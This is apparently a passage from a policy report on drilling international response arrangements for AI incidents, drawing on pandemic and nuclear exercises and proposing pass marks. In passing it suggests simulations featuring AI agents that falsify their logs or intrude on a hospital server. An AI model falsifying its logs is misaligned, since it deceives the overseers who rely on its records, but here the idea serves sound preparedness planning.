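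These criteria are better than counting laws because they require some evidence of practice, but they barely measure its quality. One drill can be enough to meet them, however badly it went, and nobody timed the responses. The seven countries might also have practised in separate groups and have no way to contact one another.

The assessment used only public information up to 31 August 2026, so it missed confidential exercises and the later agreement between the United States and China. A "no" means the researchers found no evidence. They chose the sample partly for the availability of information, and 13 of the 24 countries have high incomes, so the proportion worldwide could well be lower than seven in 24.

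### High scores before COVID-19

In October 2019, just before the pandemic, two American research bodies and the Economist Intelligence Unit published a more detailed comparison, the Global Health Security Index. It scored 195 countries out of 100 on their readiness for outbreaks. The table compares some of the scores with reported deaths.

| Country | Rank and score in 2019 | Reported COVID-19 deaths per 100,000 people by the end of 2021 |
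|---|---|---|
| United States | 1st, 83.5 | About 250 |
| United Kingdom | 2nd, 77.9 | About 220 |
| Australia | 4th, 75.5 | About 9 |
| South Korea | 9th, 70.2 | About 11 |
| New Zealand | 35th, 54.0 | About 1 |
| Vietnam | 50th, 49.1 | About 33 |

President Trump held up the ranking at a press conference in February 2020 as a sign that the United States was ready, although the index had warned that no country was fully prepared.

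The comparison is rough because countries counted deaths differently, older populations were more vulnerable, and islands could close their borders more easily. Researchers who compared 177 countries in The Lancet in 2022 found that preparedness scores did not predict infection rates, while trust in government and in other people did. Others later adjusted for age and unrecorded deaths and found that countries with higher scores did somewhat better. Even so, a high score was a poor guide to what any one government would do.

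It mostly gave credit for having laws, laboratories and plans. It could not predict that faulty test kits would delay American testing by weeks, or that leaders would disagree with their own health officials. International cooperation was even harder to score. Chatham House blames the failure of cooperation on disputes over the origin of the virus, the politicisation of expertise and competition for vaccines. An AI crisis between rivals could easily involve the first two.

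In 2016 Britain held Exercise Cygnus, a three-day simulation of a flu pandemic, which showed that its plans could not cope with a severe one. Many of the resulting recommendations were still unfinished when COVID-19 arrived, and the official inquiry later concluded that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic. Members of an AI arrangement should therefore vary their scenarios and check that somebody has fixed the faults found in the last exercise.

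### Nuclear emergency drills as a model

On 24 and 25 June 2025, more than 75 countries and 10 international organisations spent 36 hours responding to a simulated accident at Romania's Cernavodă nuclear power plant. The scenario for the exercise, called ConvEx-3, included a large release of radioactive material, and participants had to make decisions, exchange information and speak to the public in real time (IAEA, 2025). The exercise was mainly meant to let members of the conventions on early notification and assistance test their readiness for an accident that could cross borders, according to Lithuania's nuclear regulator, VATESI (2025).

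An AI arrangement could copy several features of nuclear emergency exercises. A country volunteers to host an imaginary accident, so no government has to admit a real one. Countries far from the plant also take part, because they must decide what to tell their citizens and whether to restrict food or travel. The OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency says it recorded these decisions in 2025 and joined other organisations in looking for gaps afterwards.

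The IAEA also runs smaller exercises between the large ones. Some only test whether contact points answer, and others cover one procedure, such as requesting help. The World Health Organization ran a similar exercise, Polaris II, in April 2026 to test how information and staff would move between countries.

The large nuclear exercises take place only every three to five years, so an arrangement that lasts 30 months might never hold a full exercise on that schedule. Its members could instead run an unannounced drill every month, a tabletop exercise every six months, and two full simulations, one in the first year and one before they decide whether to renew the arrangement.

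Drills need to be demanding as well as frequent. Japan held nuclear drills every year before the 2011 Fukushima accident, but the drills assumed much milder accidents. AI agents will also change faster than reactors do, so each full simulation should include something the previous one lacked, such as agents that falsify their logs.

### Pass marks

A reviewer needs a few numbers that members have agreed on before the first test. The figures below are illustrative.

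| Measure | Pass mark | How a member could game it | How to make that harder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to acknowledge a test alert | 95 per cent within 30 minutes, including nights and holidays | Set up an automatic reply, or add staff when a test is likely | Ask a question that needs a person, and choose times at random |
| Share of alerts understood correctly | 90 per cent | Copy the sender's words back, or send only simple alerts | Have the receiver explain the alert in its own language, and let a third country write some of the alerts |
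| Time for an alert to reach the owner of the affected system | 4 hours | Tell the owner beforehand | Pick the owner on the day |
| Time from activation to a first joint decision | 6 hours | Agree on something empty, such as "continue to monitor" | Count only decisions that name a measure, a target and a duration |
| Share of faults fixed within six months | 80 per cent | Record only easy faults, or declare them fixed on paper | Let the reviewer list the faults and test them again |

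For the second measure, the receiving office would state what happened, where it happened, whether the agent is still running, what the sender knows about the cause, and what the sender wants. The alert counts as understood only if all five answers are right. Some test alerts should correct an earlier message, because staff may keep working from the old version.

Australia took nine days in the Medicare case, so it would have failed the third test badly. A writer in The Strategist has proposed using the country's national emergency exercises to practise responding to AI incidents, including one that spreads across several sectors. Those exercises could also measure how quickly agencies pass news to each other.

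Members should reward avoiding needless activation as well as speed, because staff who know that every drill ends in activation will learn to activate. Perhaps a third of drills should involve a false report or a minor incident, and a government that starts a joint response in one of these should fail the drill. Members could take some cases from the ten incidents that Gomez and colleagues graded and check whether two national teams, working separately, reach the same result.

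Small numbers of tests can also mislead. An office that answers on time nine times in ten has a 12 per cent chance of passing 20 checks in a row, but only a 0.2 per cent chance of passing 60. Members can easily run 60 contact checks but will never run 60 full simulations, so the time to a joint decision will always be the least certain of the five measures.

### What a rival could learn

The main objection to joint exercises is that they reveal weaknesses. A rival could learn which office is slow at weekends, who has to approve a decision, and what investigators can see inside a network. It could use this information to time a real attack. A government might also perform badly on purpose to mislead the other side.

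Scenarios with imaginary countries, companies and servers remove part of the risk by hiding the layout of real networks and the abilities of real models. Limiting participation to duty officers and a few senior officials keeps intelligence staff and network engineers out of view. People who join such exercises already assume that the other side is watching. The former official told DefenseScoop that every meeting probably included someone there to collect information on the Americans, and added, "That's okay. We actually want to impart information."

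This reply is only partly convincing, because an exercise about an invented hospital still reveals how long a real office takes to answer. Each government could keep its detailed results private and share only whether it passed, but the other side would see when every reply arrived. Parallel exercises, in which each country works through the same scenario at home, would reveal less. However, they would not test whether Chinese staff understand an American alert, so the two sides would still need to exchange some live messages.

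That exchange can be small. In the first exercise, an AI agent from one fictional country could enter a hospital server in the other, and each duty office would have two hours to send one alert and answer one question. Each government would learn little from the other's response times that it would not learn from the first real alert. If neither government will risk an exercise this small, neither is likely to use the channel in a crisis.
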